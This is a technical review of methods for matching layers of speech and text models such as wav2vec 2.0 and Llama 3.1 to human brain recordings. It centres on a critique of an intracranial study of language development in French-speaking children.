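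A difference as small as 0.002 can be real. Millet and colleagues report differences of that size between versions of wav2vec 2.0 trained on the listeners' own language and on a foreign one, and with 412 participants the differences were highly significant. The gradient in the example could also be real, but it would still be weak evidence that the IFG works like layer 4, because layer 1 predicts the IFG nearly as well.

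With fewer participants, the choice of best layer may be unstable. *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* (2022) shows this for a vision network, where small variations in accuracy can change which layer is best for a voxel. Yang and colleagues check for this instability by drawing 5,000 random samples of their participants, with replacement, and counting how often the same layer comes out best.

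### An average that goes round in a circle

A map for a whole group also needs a way to combine the participants. Yang and colleagues average everyone's scores for each layer and then pick the best layer. Millet and colleagues pick the best layer for each participant and then average the layer numbers. An ordinary average of noisy choices drifts towards the middle of the network, and to guard against this they use a circular mean, the kind of average that suits times of day or compass directions:

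$$k^* = \frac{K+1}{2\pi}\,\mathrm{angle}\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} e^{2\pi i k_s/(K+1)}\right)$$

Here $k_s$ is the best layer for participant $s$, and $K = 19$ is the number of layers. The formula places the layers on a circle with 20 positions, 18 degrees apart. It represents each participant's best layer as an arrow from the centre and takes the average direction of the arrows. This method suits times of day, where 23:00 is close to 01:00, but layers 1 and 19 are at opposite ends of the network, and the circle leaves only one empty position between them.

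Suppose half the participants prefer layer 1 and the other half layer 18. The ordinary average is layer 9.5. On the clock face, layer 1 is at 18 degrees and layer 18 is at 324, so the shortest path between them crosses the top. Its midpoint is at 351 degrees, or layer 19.5. The map would show the voxel as matching the end of the network, beyond any layer a participant preferred.

The circular mean errs in the other direction when the split is between the first and last transformer layers. The seven convolutional blocks count as layers 1 to 7, so these are layers 8 and 19. Their circular mean is 3.5, in the middle of the convolutional blocks.

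When participants choose neighbouring layers, the circular mean is close to the ordinary one and the problem disappears. These examples therefore don't prove that the published map is wrong, but they make a voxel's colour hard to interpret without knowing how much the participants agreed. The length of the average arrow would help, since it is close to 1 when they agree and close to 0 when their choices are spread around the circle. But it can also be high when participants disagree. In the split between layers 1 and 18, it is 0.89 even though the two layers are far apart in the network.

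Antonello and colleagues instead fit one model per layer, combine the predictions with weights that add up to one, and report the weighted average of the layer numbers. This method isn't circular, but a voxel with half its weight on layer 1 and half on layer 18 gets a value of 9.5, even if layer 9 predicts it badly.

### What a deep layer adds

Tiny differences between layers are harder to overstate with layer gain, because the size of the gain is part of the result. Evanson and colleagues define it as $R(0.1+0.8) - R(0.1)$, where 0.1 and 0.8 are the relative depths of the shallow and deep layers. A positive gain is evidence that the deep layer carries information about the area's activity that the regression could not get from the shallow layer.

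However, gains may be largest where the recording is cleanest, because useful features can raise the score more there, so a map of gains does not by itself show a hierarchy. To argue that an area favours the deep layer, one would also want the reverse gain from adding the shallow layer to the deep one, $R(s+d) - R(d)$, which should be small in that area and larger in early auditory cortex.

Unique variance applies the same subtraction to $R^2$, as de Heer and colleagues did with their spectral, articulatory and semantic features. The two measures can rank areas differently. A layer gain of 0.01 corresponds to an extra 0.11% of variance explained when $R$ rises from 0.05 to 0.06, but an extra 0.41% when it rises from 0.20 to 0.21.

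With more than two layers, overlap becomes a serious problem. Lin, Naselaris and colleagues (2023), in *Stacked regressions and structured variance partitioning for interpretable brain maps*, note that each layer's unique variance will look small if the model already contains all the other layers, because neighbouring layers hold much of the same information. They suggest adding layers from the shallow end until the model reaches 95% of the variance that all layers together explain. The last layer added is the deepest one needed, and repeating the process from the deep end gives the shallowest.

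In the invented example, layer 1 alone explains 96% as much variance in the IFG as layers 1 and 4 together, so the IFG does not need to be matched to a deeper layer. The same is true of the STG, so there is no longer a gradient in layer depth between the two areas.

In the IFG column, layers 1 and 4 together score 0.051, which is less than layer 4 alone. Adding features to an ordinary regression can worsen its predictions on held-out data, even though it can't worsen the fit to the training data, where the regression can give the new features a weight of zero. Every extra weight is estimated from noisy data, and if the new features add little information, the errors in their weights hurt the predictions more than the information helps.

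Antonello and colleagues encountered this problem with very large text models. They had about 33,000 scans per person. With four delayed copies of each feature, a model with 30 billion parameters gave them 28,672 features, and the next larger one, with 66 billion, gave them 36,864, more than the number of scans. Their scores stopped improving at about 30 billion parameters, and the researchers suspect that the width of the layers caused this. A wide layer can therefore score lower than a narrow one even if it contains more of the relevant information.

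A joint model also suffers if it applies one penalty to all its features. *Neural encoding of linguistic features during natural sentence reading* (2025) lists reasons why two sets of features may need different penalties, including their size and how well they predict. A penalty that suits the shallow layer may be too weak or too strong for the deep one. Banded ridge regression gives each set its own:

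$$\min_{W_s,\,W_d} \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{train}} (Y_t - W_s X_{s,t} - W_d X_{d,t})^2 + \lambda_s \lVert W_s\rVert^2 + \lambda_d \lVert W_d\rVert^2$$

If the deep layer doesn't help prediction, the procedure can choose a large $\lambda_d$, which shrinks that layer's weights nearly to zero. Lin and colleagues use another method, called stacking, which fits each layer separately and then combines the predictions, so the last step has very few weights to estimate. In fMRI data from people looking at pictures, their stacked model beat the best single layer in all of the 2,000 best-predicted voxels, whereas one regression on all the layers together often did worse than the best single layer.

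Evanson and colleagues join the two layers and use one penalty per electrode. They also reduce the activations to 50 components, but it is unclear whether the joint model has 50 in total or 50 from each layer. If it has 50 in total, the two layers share them, and the joint model may lose some of the information the shallow model used. If it has 100, the regression has twice as many weights to estimate. Either way, the gain could easily be slightly below zero, whether the deep layer adds nothing or a little. A positive gain is therefore stronger evidence that the deep layer adds information than the lack of a gain is that it doesn't.

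### Differences between layers, and order in time

Yang and colleagues compare every pair of layers instead of choosing two in advance. Their main model has 12 layers, which make 66 pairs, and they test each pair in 416 brain regions. If two layers are interchangeable, the sign of each participant's difference in score is arbitrary, so they randomly flip the signs many times to see how large an average difference arises by chance. They then report the share of regions where the two layers in a pair differ.

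This avoids the risk of picking two unrepresentative layers, but one can infer order from a significant difference only by checking its direction in each region. A non-significant difference is also weak evidence that two layers are equal. Suppose the true difference is 0.002 and varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.005. With 28 participants, the number of French listeners in the study, the average would be about twice its standard error, too small to remain significant after correction for 416 tests. With the 412 participants in Millet and colleagues' study, it would be about eight times its standard error.

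None of these four statistics involves the timing of the response. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, and Raugel and colleagues look for an order in time instead. Raugel and colleagues take nine layers, at depths from 0.1 to 0.9, and decode each from MEG at every moment around a word's onset. For each layer they find the period in which the score is at least 95% of that layer's maximum, and take the middle of the period as the time of the best match, $T_l$. The lag-layer correlation is then

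$$r = \mathrm{corr}(\text{depth}_l,\ T_l)$$

This can reveal a sequence within a single area, which a map of best layers would miss. Like such maps, it doesn't show how large the differences are, because a correlation measures how regular the order is. If the nine layers peaked in order, 2 milliseconds apart, from 400 to 416 milliseconds, the correlation would be 1, even though the whole sequence would last only 16 milliseconds, about half the interval between samples in the recordings that Raugel and colleagues used.

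The nine layers are also not independent data points. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their times tend to change smoothly from one end of the network to the other, and any smooth change in the right direction gives a high correlation. The usual $p$-value assumes independent points, so it will be too small.

$T_l$ is the middle of the period in which a layer matches the brain, so it depends on how long the match lasts as well as when it starts. If two layers begin to match the brain at the same moment, the one whose match fades more slowly has a later $T_l$. A high lag-layer correlation could therefore mean that deeper layers match activity that lasts longer, rather than activity that starts later. The decoding curves show when each match begins as well as when it peaks, so they can separate the two cases.

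## Wav2vec 2.0 and Llama 3.1 tested on the same intracranial recordings

Evanson and colleagues applied two of these measures, layer gain and decoding over time, to wav2vec 2.0 and Llama 3.1. They used the same electrodes, story and regression for both models, so differences between listeners cannot explain why only one model showed an effect of depth.

The participants were French-speaking epilepsy patients at the Rothschild Foundation Hospital in Paris. Each had a smartphone with the French audiobook of *The Little Prince*, split into nine ten-minute segments, and could play any segment at any time during a stay of about five days. The average participant heard 40 of the 90 minutes, or 6,146 words. One person was implanted twice, six months apart, and counts as two of the 46 participants.

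The participants had 7,427 electrodes in total. Each "electrode" is the voltage difference between two neighbouring contacts on a probe, which cancels activity that reaches both from far away. The researchers kept only fluctuations between 0.05 and 20 Hz. They divided the participants into three age groups: 2 to 5, 6 to 11, and 12 or older.

### Phonemes and words without a network

Before testing the models' layers, Evanson and colleagues looked for a hierarchy using linguistic features. Twelve phonetic features described each speech sound, for example whether it was voiced, nasal or a plosive such as "p". The lexical features described how common each word is and its part of speech, such as noun or verb, but not its meaning.

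An encoding model with all these features gave the following average brain scores:

| Area | Ages 2–5 | Ages 6–11 | Ages 12+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 0.053 | 0.129 | 0.116 |
| STS | 0.040 | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| Occipital cortex | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.011 |

The occipital cortex, which mainly handles vision, served as a control. Its scores were not significantly above chance in any age group.

To separate the effects of phonetic and lexical features, the researchers fitted a second model with only the phonetic features and measured how much the lexical features added. Phonetic features predicted best in the superior temporal gyrus (STG), but they were also significant in many other areas. The gain from lexical features was spread more evenly over the cortex, and the anterior temporal lobe (ATL) stood out (p = 0.029). But the ATL result comes from dividing the gain by the phonetic score, which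 inflates the gain in areas where phonetic features predict poorly. For example, a gain of 0.002 becomes 2% if the phonetic score is 0.1 and 20% if it is 0.01.

Phonetic information was concentrated in one place, while word information was almost everywhere. This is some evidence for a spatial order, but it doesn't show a sequence of areas in which word information gradually replaces phonetic information.

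Phonetic and lexical features differed more clearly in timing. Decoding of phonetic features peaked about 150 milliseconds after a phoneme began and quickly fell back to chance. Decoding of lexical features peaked about 350 milliseconds after a word began and stayed above chance for up to two seconds.

Phonetic features are timed from the start of the phoneme and lexical features from the start of the word, so the 200 milliseconds between the peaks are not simply the time the brain needs to get from sounds to words. A word takes up nearly 400 milliseconds of the recording on average, including pauses, and a listener often has to hear a good part of it to recognize it.

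Lexical decoding also began to rise up to a second before the word. Listeners may have been predicting the word, but there is a simpler possible explanation based on grammar. Nouns often follow articles, so a decoder can use the brain's response to an article to predict a noun, even if the brain isn't predicting one. The same dependence between neighbouring words could also prolong decoding after the word.

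The phonetic results have a different weakness, because the models included no acoustic features such as loudness. Vowels are louder than most consonants, and plosives start with a burst, so an electrode that responded only to loudness would still get a positive phonetic score. Some of the responses that Evanson and colleagues call phonetic may therefore be acoustic. De Heer and colleagues included spectral features in their fMRI study to guard against this problem.

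### What the deep layer of wav2vec 2.0 added

Even an untrained wav2vec 2.0 predicted activity in speech areas, because a network with random weights still passes on the rise and fall of the speech. Training improved the predictions of both wav2vec 2.0 and Llama 3.1, most of all in the STG and the superior temporal sulcus (STS).

The gain from the deep layer of wav2vec 2.0 averaged 0.0113 and was very consistent across participants. Evanson and colleagues give its p-value as "p<10e8", presumably meaning $p<10^{-8}$.

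It was also small. The figure is an average over all electrodes, including many outside the speech areas, so it can't be compared directly with the score of a single area. As a rough guide, it is about a fifth of the linguistic features' STG score in the youngest children and a tenth of their STG score in the oldest group. Raising a score of 0.116 by 0.0113 would increase the variance explained from 1.3% to 1.6%.

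The gain was widespread and peaked in areas associated with language, particularly the STG, STS, ATL and inferior parietal lobule (IPL). In a simple hierarchy, the deep layer should help most in the latest areas, but the STG and STS come early. These areas may contain the more abstract information found in the deep layer, which would fit de Heer and colleagues' map, where features of meaning already predicted responses well in and around the STS. Alternatively, electrodes there may simply record the clearest responses to speech. Phonetic scores also peaked in the STG, and the benefit of training peaked in both the STG and STS, so a peak in these areas is weak evidence about depth in particular.

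Evanson and colleagues don't report the reverse gain, from adding the shallow layer to the deep one, or the layer gain divided by the shallow layer's score. Either would help to decide between these explanations. Including Heschl's gyrus in the STG also makes the results harder to interpret. In *Intracranial mapping of linguistic structure building during listening speech comprehension*, many of the contacts that followed the rhythm of syllables were in Heschl's gyrus, while contacts in the outer STG responded less strongly.

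The gain in the ATL and IPL is better evidence for a spatial order. Linguistic features did not reach significance there in every age group, so unusually clear recordings are a less likely explanation for the gain.

*Language Acquisition in Brains and Algorithms* (Evanson, Bulteau and colleagues, 2023), an earlier conference abstract on the project's first 30 children, reported that early layers of wav2vec 2.0 predicted primary auditory cortex well and that deeper layers explained higher areas, but only in older children. It also reported that response delays grew with distance from primary auditory cortex only in the older children. The 2025 paper repeats neither finding. It reports a widespread gain from the deep layer and describes the timing of phonetic and lexical information as similar across ages, apart from weaker word information in the youngest. The abstract gives no numbers, so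 it can't supply the evidence missing from the 2025 paper.

In the decoding analysis, the deep layer matched brain activity for longer than the shallow one, much as lexical features had lasted longer than phonetic ones. This difference in duration doesn't show that the match with the deep layer began later. It could also come from the model. If the deep layer's activations change slowly, its vector for one word will resemble its vector a second later, and a decoder could predict the earlier vector from brain activity that reflects only the later speech. Ruling this out would require measuring how quickly each layer's activations change over the story and correcting for it.

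It is also unclear which shallow layer the researchers used. They place it 10% of the way through an architecture with convolutional and transformer layers. If the count includes only the 12 transformer layers, this is about the first of them, where each vector can already draw on surrounding sound. If it includes the convolutional blocks, it is about the second block. Based on the filter sizes that Baevski and colleagues give, each vector there covers just 1.25 milliseconds of sound, far less than a phoneme. It would be much easier for a deep layer to add information beyond that block than beyond the first transformer layer.

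### A speech model that had probably never heard French

The training data limits what the deep layer can contain, and further documentation removes most of the doubt about whether wav2vec 2.0 was trained on 53,000 hours of speech or 960.

The documentation for PyTorch's *WAV2VEC2_BASE*, another release of the base model, also gives the smaller number and names the source as LibriSpeech, which OpenSLR describes as read English speech. In the original paper, Baevski and colleagues report results for the base model only with LibriSpeech. Evanson and colleagues used Facebook's *Wav2Vec2-Base*, whose page mentions 53,000 hours only because it reproduces the original paper's abstract. That may be how the number ended up in the 2025 study.

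So the model almost certainly learned from 960 hours of English. The larger collection would not have helped much with French either, since it consists of English audiobooks.

This makes it unlikely that the gain is purely lexical. A network trained without any French can't have learned which French sound sequences form words, or what they mean, except where they resemble English ones. Its deep layer more likely adds information that carries over between languages, such as classes of speech sound, syllables, intonation or cues to where words begin. Such information could still help predict ATL activity, so a gain there is not evidence that the layer and the ATL share representations of word meaning.

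In Millet and colleagues' fMRI study, models trained on the listeners' own language predicted brain activity only slightly better than models trained on a foreign one. A French wav2vec 2.0 might therefore show a somewhat larger gain on the intracranial recordings, but probably not a much larger one.

In another respect, the correction strengthens the paper's argument. The paper converts 53,000 hours of speech into about 500 million text tokens, and contrasts the few million words that children need with the far greater exposure of language models. If wav2vec 2.0 was trained on only 960 hours, the contrast mostly disappears for that model, because it learned whatever its deep layer shares with the brain from an amount of speech that a child could plausibly hear.

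### Why a deep layer of Llama 3.1 might add nothing

The study's tests are one-tailed by default, so the p-value of 0.929 for Llama 3.1's change of -0.001 comes from testing whether the deep layer improved the predictions. Testing the opposite hypothesis would give about 0.07, so the deep layer, if anything, made the predictions slightly worse. The decoding curves showed no difference in timing either, since both layers matched brain activity for a long time.

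Evanson and colleagues suggest that there is no depth effect because the first layer of Llama 3.1 already represents words. This is very likely at least part of the explanation, and it fits the finding that the shallow layer matches the recordings for a long time, much as the lexical features do. Raugel and colleagues, whose study shares a senior author with this one, also found that the first layers they tested in text models, including the closely related Llama 3, already matched MEG recordings fairly well.

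But this explanation covers only why Llama 3.1 shows no step from sound to words. A deep layer also has information about how words combine, and if the cortex tracks phrases and sentences, some of that information should improve the prediction. The explanation must therefore also assume either that the recordings contain little beyond single words that a linear model could pick up, or that the shallow layer already has the context that matters.

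The second possibility is serious because the shallow layer, about layer 3, already contains information from earlier words. Repeating the analysis with layer 0, which contains no context, would be a simple test. If the deep layer improved on layer 0 but not on layer 3, the useful context must already be present by layer 3. If it improved on neither, the problem would lie in the recordings or the analysis.

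#### A peak between the two layers

The choice of two layers creates another problem. In several studies the best layer of a text model lies somewhere between the two that Evanson and colleagues picked:

| Study | Models | Recordings | Where the score peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* | Six OPT and Pythia models | fMRI and ECoG, English podcasts | 40–70% of depth |
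| Lei, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* | 14 models, including an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 | fMRI, *The Little Prince* in Mandarin | Middle layers in most cases |
| *Large Language Model-based FMRI Encoding of Language Functions* (2024) | Llama 2 with 32 layers | fMRI | Layers 7–16, then a gradual decline |
| Antonello and colleagues | Two large models from the first LLaMA family | fMRI, English podcasts | Relatively early layers, then a slow decline |

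Cheng and colleagues explain the peak by arguing that a text model first builds increasingly abstract features of its input and then, in its later layers, uses them to predict the next token. If so, layer 26 of Llama 3.1 is further along in the computation than layer 16 but not necessarily more abstract, and comparing only layers 3 and 26 misses the peak between them.

A peak in the middle cannot explain the missing gain by itself, though. It makes it likely that the two layers have similar scores, but layers with similar scores may contain different information, in which case combining them would still help. Suppose each layer alone has a score of $r$, and the two sets of predictions correlate with each other at $c$. With ideal weights, the best combination of the two predictions scores

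$$R_{\text{joint}} = r\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+c}}$$

If layers 3 and 26 each score $r = 0.10$ alone, their joint score is 0.141 when their predictions are uncorrelated and 0.103 when they correlate at 0.9. For the gain to stay below 0.001, the correlation must exceed 0.96. So either the two layers predict nearly the same activity, or the error from estimating extra weights with 40 minutes of data cancelled a small gain. Adding layer 16 to layer 3 would be a better test, because layer 16 may contain useful information that is partly lost by layer 26.

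#### What the analysis could have missed

The average over all electrodes can hide a local effect. A deep layer of Llama 3.1 might help only in areas that combine words. If it raised the score by 0.01 at one electrode in ten, and the extra weights lowered it by 0.002 at the others, the average change would be close to -0.001. Evanson and colleagues map the change at each electrode, but they don't average it by area for Llama 3.1 or break it down by age, although word information was weakest in the youngest children.

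The reduction to 50 components may also have removed what distinguishes the layers. The methods section describes rescaling every wav2vec 2.0 activation to the same variance before the reduction, but doesn't mention this step for Llama 3.1. If the researchers skipped it for Llama 3.1, the few activations that vary most could dominate the components of both layers.

However, using 50 components does not always erase the differences between layers. Raugel and colleagues also used 50, and the layers of their text models still matched the brain at different times. Their scores peaked at a depth of about 0.6, again between the layers that Evanson and colleagues compared. Raugel and colleagues also had ten hours of listening data from each of three people and analysed mainly nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which may have made differences between layers easier to see.

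The encoding model also covers only the first second after each feature, while lexical information lasted up to two seconds in the decoding analysis. The model could therefore miss part of a slow response to a combination of several words, although the vectors for later words would capture some of what it missed.

None of these objections shows that a depth effect for Llama 3.1 exists. The same analysis found a clear gain for wav2vec 2.0 in the same brains, so it can detect a large enough contribution from a deep layer. A gain of 0.0113 across the whole brain is therefore unlikely for this pair of Llama layers. But the analysis could easily have missed a gain that was a few times smaller, confined to a few areas, or provided only by a middle layer. Of the explanations above, the choice of layers seems the most probable, because studies with several models and kinds of recording found that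 the best layer lies between the two depths tested here.

### Changes with age

The study is mainly about development, where Llama 3.1 did show an effect. The table gives one-tailed p-values for the hypothesis that the older group in each pair has higher scores. The decoding rows for the two models use each model's best-decoded layer, and the training gain is the difference between the trained and untrained model.

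| Measure | 2–5 vs 6–11 | 2–5 vs 12+ | 6–11 vs 12+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding of phonetic features | 0.128 | 0.387 | 0.643 |
| Decoding of lexical features | 0.039 | 0.034 | 0.569 |
| Decoding of wav2vec 2.0 | 0.060 | 0.234 | 0.722 |
| Layer gain of wav2vec 2.0 | 0.031 | 0.0495 | 0.700 |
| Decoding of Llama 3.1 | 0.019 | 0.031 | 0.569 |
| Training gain of Llama 3.1 | 0.021 | 0.041 | not given |

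Evanson and colleagues conclude that phonetic information is already present at ages two to five, while word information develops later and spreads to more areas. In the youngest group, they found clear linguistic information in the STG but could not detect any in the IPL, the ATL or their frontal region. Word information differed significantly between the youngest and oldest groups in the frontal region (p = 0.024) and the ATL (p = 0.044).

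The pattern is plausible, and every significant difference is between the youngest children and an older group. But none of these differences remains significant after correcting for the three pairs of groups, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.017. The rows also don't confirm one another independently, because they come from the same children. If recordings from the youngest were noisier, or if those children paid less attention to the story, several rows would change together.

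The comparison of phonetic and lexical features is meant to rule out noise as the explanation, since noise should affect both. But a significant difference in one (p = 0.039) and a non-significant difference in the other (p = 0.128) do not show that the two differ. That requires testing directly whether lexical decoding improves more with age than phonetic decoding. The comparison of the two models has the same problem (p = 0.019 for Llama 3.1 and p = 0.060 for wav2vec 2.0).

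Training improved the encoding scores of both models in every age group, including the youngest. The training gain of Llama 3.1 was already larger at ages 6 to 11 than at ages 2 to 5, and the oldest group starts at 12, so it is not limited to adults. The abstract's claim that the representations the models acquired through training "can only be identified in the adult human brain" is stronger than these results support.

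The paper lists several limitations. All the patients had severe epilepsy, so their language development may not be typical. The sample is much larger than in most intracranial studies of speech, many of which had 3 to 12 participants, but it is modest for comparing ages. Surgeons rarely implant intracranial electrodes in children under two, so the study could not cover the period when children learn most of the sounds of their language. An audiobook also contains too few examples of rare sentence structures to study them separately.

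### Other recordings from children

Evanson and colleagues posted the study in May 2025. The closest thing to a replication of its developmental results is *Hierarchical speech encoding in the developing brain*, a conference report by Kries, Ervin and colleagues (2026). They recorded from 101 children and young people with epilepsy, aged 3 to 23, with about 13,000 electrodes. As in the French study, encoding of lexical features became stronger with age and encoding of phonetic features did not. But encoding of an acoustic feature also became stronger, which doesn't fit the idea that only the higher levels develop late.

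The two studies agree less closely than they seem to, because they define "lexical" differently. Kries and colleagues measured how unexpected each phoneme is and how uncertain the next one is, while the French study used the frequency and part of speech of whole words. This probably explains why Kries and colleagues found a gap of only 20 milliseconds between the phonetic peak (185 milliseconds) and the lexical peak (205 milliseconds), compared with 200 milliseconds in the French study. Each participant also heard only three minutes of speech.

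The growth with age appeared only in the larger sample. *The developmental trajectory and neuroanatomical correlates of speech comprehension* (Kries, Ervin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of 42 participants, found no significant relation between age and the decoding of any feature. Every feature was most often decodable in the left planum temporale, a part of the upper temporal lobe that Evanson and colleagues include in the STG. In the 2026 study, electrode location accounted for 12% of the variance in encoding scores. This is a concern for any comparison of age groups, including the French one, because each group consists of different people with electrodes in different places.

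A third set of recordings conflicts with the claim that phonetic information is present early. Hamilton, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Speech and Language Development Using Intracranial Recordings*, studied 50 patients aged 4 to 21 who watched films. Heschl's gyrus responded robustly to acoustic information at every age, but robust responses to phoneme categories emerged only in early adolescence.

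Part of the conflict may come from the signal, since Hamilton and colleagues measured fast activity between 70 and 150 Hz, which Evanson and colleagues filtered out. But the French study's lack of acoustic features could be just as important. If a young child's auditory cortex follows the sound of speech without yet sorting it into phonemes, phonetic features would still predict its activity, because they rise and fall with the sound. Consistent with this, Kries and colleagues found that phonetic features explained significant activity beyond the other features at 95% fewer electrodes than acoustic or lexical features did.

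*Language development in the brain* (Michalowski, 2026) describes brain scans of hundreds of children and adolescents without implanted electrodes, in which the language network was also still changing in older children. No one compared shallow and deep layers of a model in this work or in the other intracranial studies, so they can support the developmental results but not the difference between wav2vec 2.0 and Llama 3.1. Another group could test layer 0 or layer 16 of Llama 3.1 on the French recordings without collecting new data, but Evanson and colleagues share the recordings only on request because they are sensitive.

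## Speech models and the path outward from auditory cortex

Evanson and colleagues compared two layers of wav2vec 2.0, which is enough to show that a deep layer adds information, but not that the best-matching layer gets steadily deeper along the cortex. Other researchers have tested every layer of many speech and audio models, and most found that deeper layers match areas further from Heschl's gyrus. They disagree about how fine-grained this order is and whether the deep layers contain anything about meaning.

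### An order first found with two-second sounds

In 2018, Kell and colleagues trained a network to recognise words and musical genres. They compared its stages with fMRI recordings from eight people who heard 165 two-second natural sounds. Middle stages best predicted primary auditory cortex, while deeper stages best predicted the surrounding non-primary auditory cortex.

Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, checked whether this result depended on the particular network. They tested 19 networks, nine public and ten of their own, on the same recordings and on a second set from 20 more listeners. They compared the networks with a standard model of auditory cortex, a fixed bank of filters with no training.

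Fifteen of the networks predicted auditory cortex better than the benchmark. In nearly all of these, the stage that best predicted non-primary cortex was deeper than the stage that best predicted primary cortex. Shuffling the weights within each stage removed this order. Shuffling preserves the architecture, so the order must depend on what the networks learned, and not only on deep stages pooling over longer stretches of sound.

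This is solid evidence, but only for an order with two steps. When Tuckute and colleagues divided non-primary cortex into anterior, lateral and posterior regions, the best stage did not differ significantly between the three. They also used a second measure of similarity, which compares how alike each pair of sounds is in the network and in the brain. It showed the same two steps, but the best stage for a given region often differed from the one found with the first measure. The best stages from the two measures correlated with an $R^2$ of only 0.21, although each measure gave consistent results across the two sets of listeners. A claim that a particular stage corresponds to a particular area would therefore be fragile.

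The order also does not seem to be specific to language, since the 15 networks included two that had learned only to sort music by genre. The path from primary to non-primary cortex may correspond to a shift from simple to complex features of sound in general.

Tuckute and colleagues tested a version of wav2vec 2.0 that outputs written characters, and it predicted auditory cortex worse than all of their own main networks did. They suspect that training on clean speech was the cause, because their own word and speaker networks also got worse when they retrained them without background noise.

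### The same order in people listening to stories

Millet and colleagues extended the comparison to continuous speech and the whole cortex. Each of their 412 listeners (351 English, 33 Mandarin and 28 French speakers) heard about an hour of audiobooks. They trained a separate wav2vec 2.0 model on 600 hours of speech in each language. The first transformer layers best predicted activity in Heschl's gyrus, while deeper layers best predicted activity in the superior temporal sulcus (STS) and inferior frontal gyrus (IFG). This progression from earlier to deeper layers continued into motor areas.

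A map of best layers doesn't show how much better each one is than the other layers, and this map also relies on the circular mean. Comparing differently trained models may be more informative. The table gives brain scores for the larger of the two groups of English speakers.

| Version of wav2vec 2.0 | Heschl's gyrus | STG | STS | IFG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.192 | 0.071 | 0.044 | 0.024 |
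| Trained on non-speech sounds | 0.205 | 0.081 | 0.055 | 0.028 |
| Trained on a foreign language | 0.211 | 0.086 | 0.059 | 0.031 |
| Trained on the listeners' language | 0.214 | 0.089 | 0.063 | 0.034 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.287 | 0.181 | 0.196 | 0.149 |

Most of the native model's score doesn't depend on having learned speech. Millet and colleagues write that the untrained model reaches 67% of the native model's score in the STS and superior temporal gyrus (STG), and the non-speech model reaches 87%. The scores in their table give about 70% for the untrained model and 87% for the non-speech model in the STS, but 80% and 91% in the STG, so the effect of training in the STG is even smaller than the percentages in the text imply.

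Measured against the noise ceiling, training adds between 7 and 10 percentage points to the model's score in each of Heschl's gyrus, the STG, the STS and the IFG. The untrained network's score varies much more, from 67% of the ceiling in Heschl's gyrus to only 16% in the IFG. Training therefore accounts for a larger share of the native model's score in later areas, about 10% in Heschl's gyrus, 20% in the STG and 30% in the STS and IFG. This pattern looks like a hierarchy and doesn't require choosing a best layer, but it comes mainly from the untrained network's lower scores in the later areas. Further from Heschl's gyrus, the raw sound explains less of the predictable activity, and training makes up only a small part of the difference.

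The trained model's match therefore weakens along the path outward, from 74% of the ceiling in Heschl's gyrus to 40% in the STG, 31% in the STS and 23% in the IFG. A deep layer can be the best match for the IFG and still miss more than three quarters of what a model could predict there.

### Little sign of a preference in Heschl's gyrus

In a full hierarchy, shallow layers should predict the earliest areas better than deep layers do. Shallow layers could predict early areas better than they predict other areas and still not meet this condition. *Self-supervised models of audio effectively explain human cortical responses to speech* (Vaidya, Jain and Huth, 2022) shows why the difference matters.

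Six people listened to more than five hours of stories from *The Moth Radio Hour* in an fMRI scanner. The researchers tested every layer of four speech models, including wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which share an architecture. Both learn by filling in hidden stretches of sound, but HuBERT predicts a category for each stretch, while wav2vec 2.0 picks the right unit from among decoys. In both models, upper-middle layers predicted cortical responses best overall, and HuBERT's layer 9 had the highest score of any layer tested.

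Vaidya and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the scores to find out which voxels favoured which layers of HuBERT. One component, which contrasted lower with upper-middle layers, explained 57% of the variation. Primary auditory cortex was at the lower-layer end, and the angular gyrus and precuneus, an area on the inner face of the parietal lobe, were at the other.

Before this analysis, however, the researchers subtracted each layer's average over all voxels and each voxel's average over all layers. Suppose layer 9's prediction score is 0.06 higher than layer 1's on average across the cortex, but only 0.01 higher in primary auditory cortex. After the subtraction, layer 1 will appear to be the better model of primary auditory cortex, even though layer 9 predicts it better. The real data may be similar, since Vaidya and colleagues describe the lower layers as only comparable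 with the upper-middle ones in primary auditory cortex. Their result is good evidence that a deep layer's advantage grows with distance from Heschl's gyrus, but not that a shallow layer is the better model of Heschl's gyrus.

Intracranial recordings support the same conclusion. In *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks*, Li, Anumanchipalli and colleagues (2023) recorded from nine English-speaking patients who listened to short sentences. They also included two earlier stages, the auditory nerve and the inferior colliculus, a relay in the midbrain. They scored a HuBERT layer at each stage by dividing the variance it explained by the variance that 208 acoustic and phonetic features explained, so a score of 1.23 means that the layer explained 23% more.

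| Stage | Best transformer layer of 12 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Auditory nerve (simulated) | 1 | 1.40 |
| Inferior colliculus (simulated) | 1 | 1.76 |
| Heschl's gyrus | 1, but all about equal | 1.03 |
| STG | 10 | 1.23 |

The order runs from the ear to the STG, except at Heschl's gyrus, the first cortical stage, which all the transformer layers predicted about equally well. None of them significantly outperformed the acoustic and phonetic features there. The evidence for the two earliest stages is also weaker than the table suggests, because Li and colleagues simulated the auditory nerve and midbrain instead of recording from them, and used the simulated nerve's output as input to the simulated midbrain. The top half of the table therefore shows that shallow layers resemble the standard theory of early hearing, but doesn't directly test whether they resemble the brain.

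The gap has at least two possible explanations. Li and colleagues point to evidence that the STG has its own input. If it does, there is no reason to expect a neat progression from Heschl's gyrus to the STG. A simpler possibility is that deep layers still carry the acoustic information that predicts Heschl's gyrus, in which case the tie would reflect the network more than the cortex.

Even within the STG, not all electrodes match deep layers best. Electrodes with a sustained response to speech matched layer 10 best, though layers 6 through 12 did not differ significantly. Electrodes that responded mainly to the start of a sentence matched layer 5 best, but only the first transformer layer was significantly worse. An average over the STG therefore mixes electrodes that match the deeper half of the network best with electrodes that match almost all layers about equally well.

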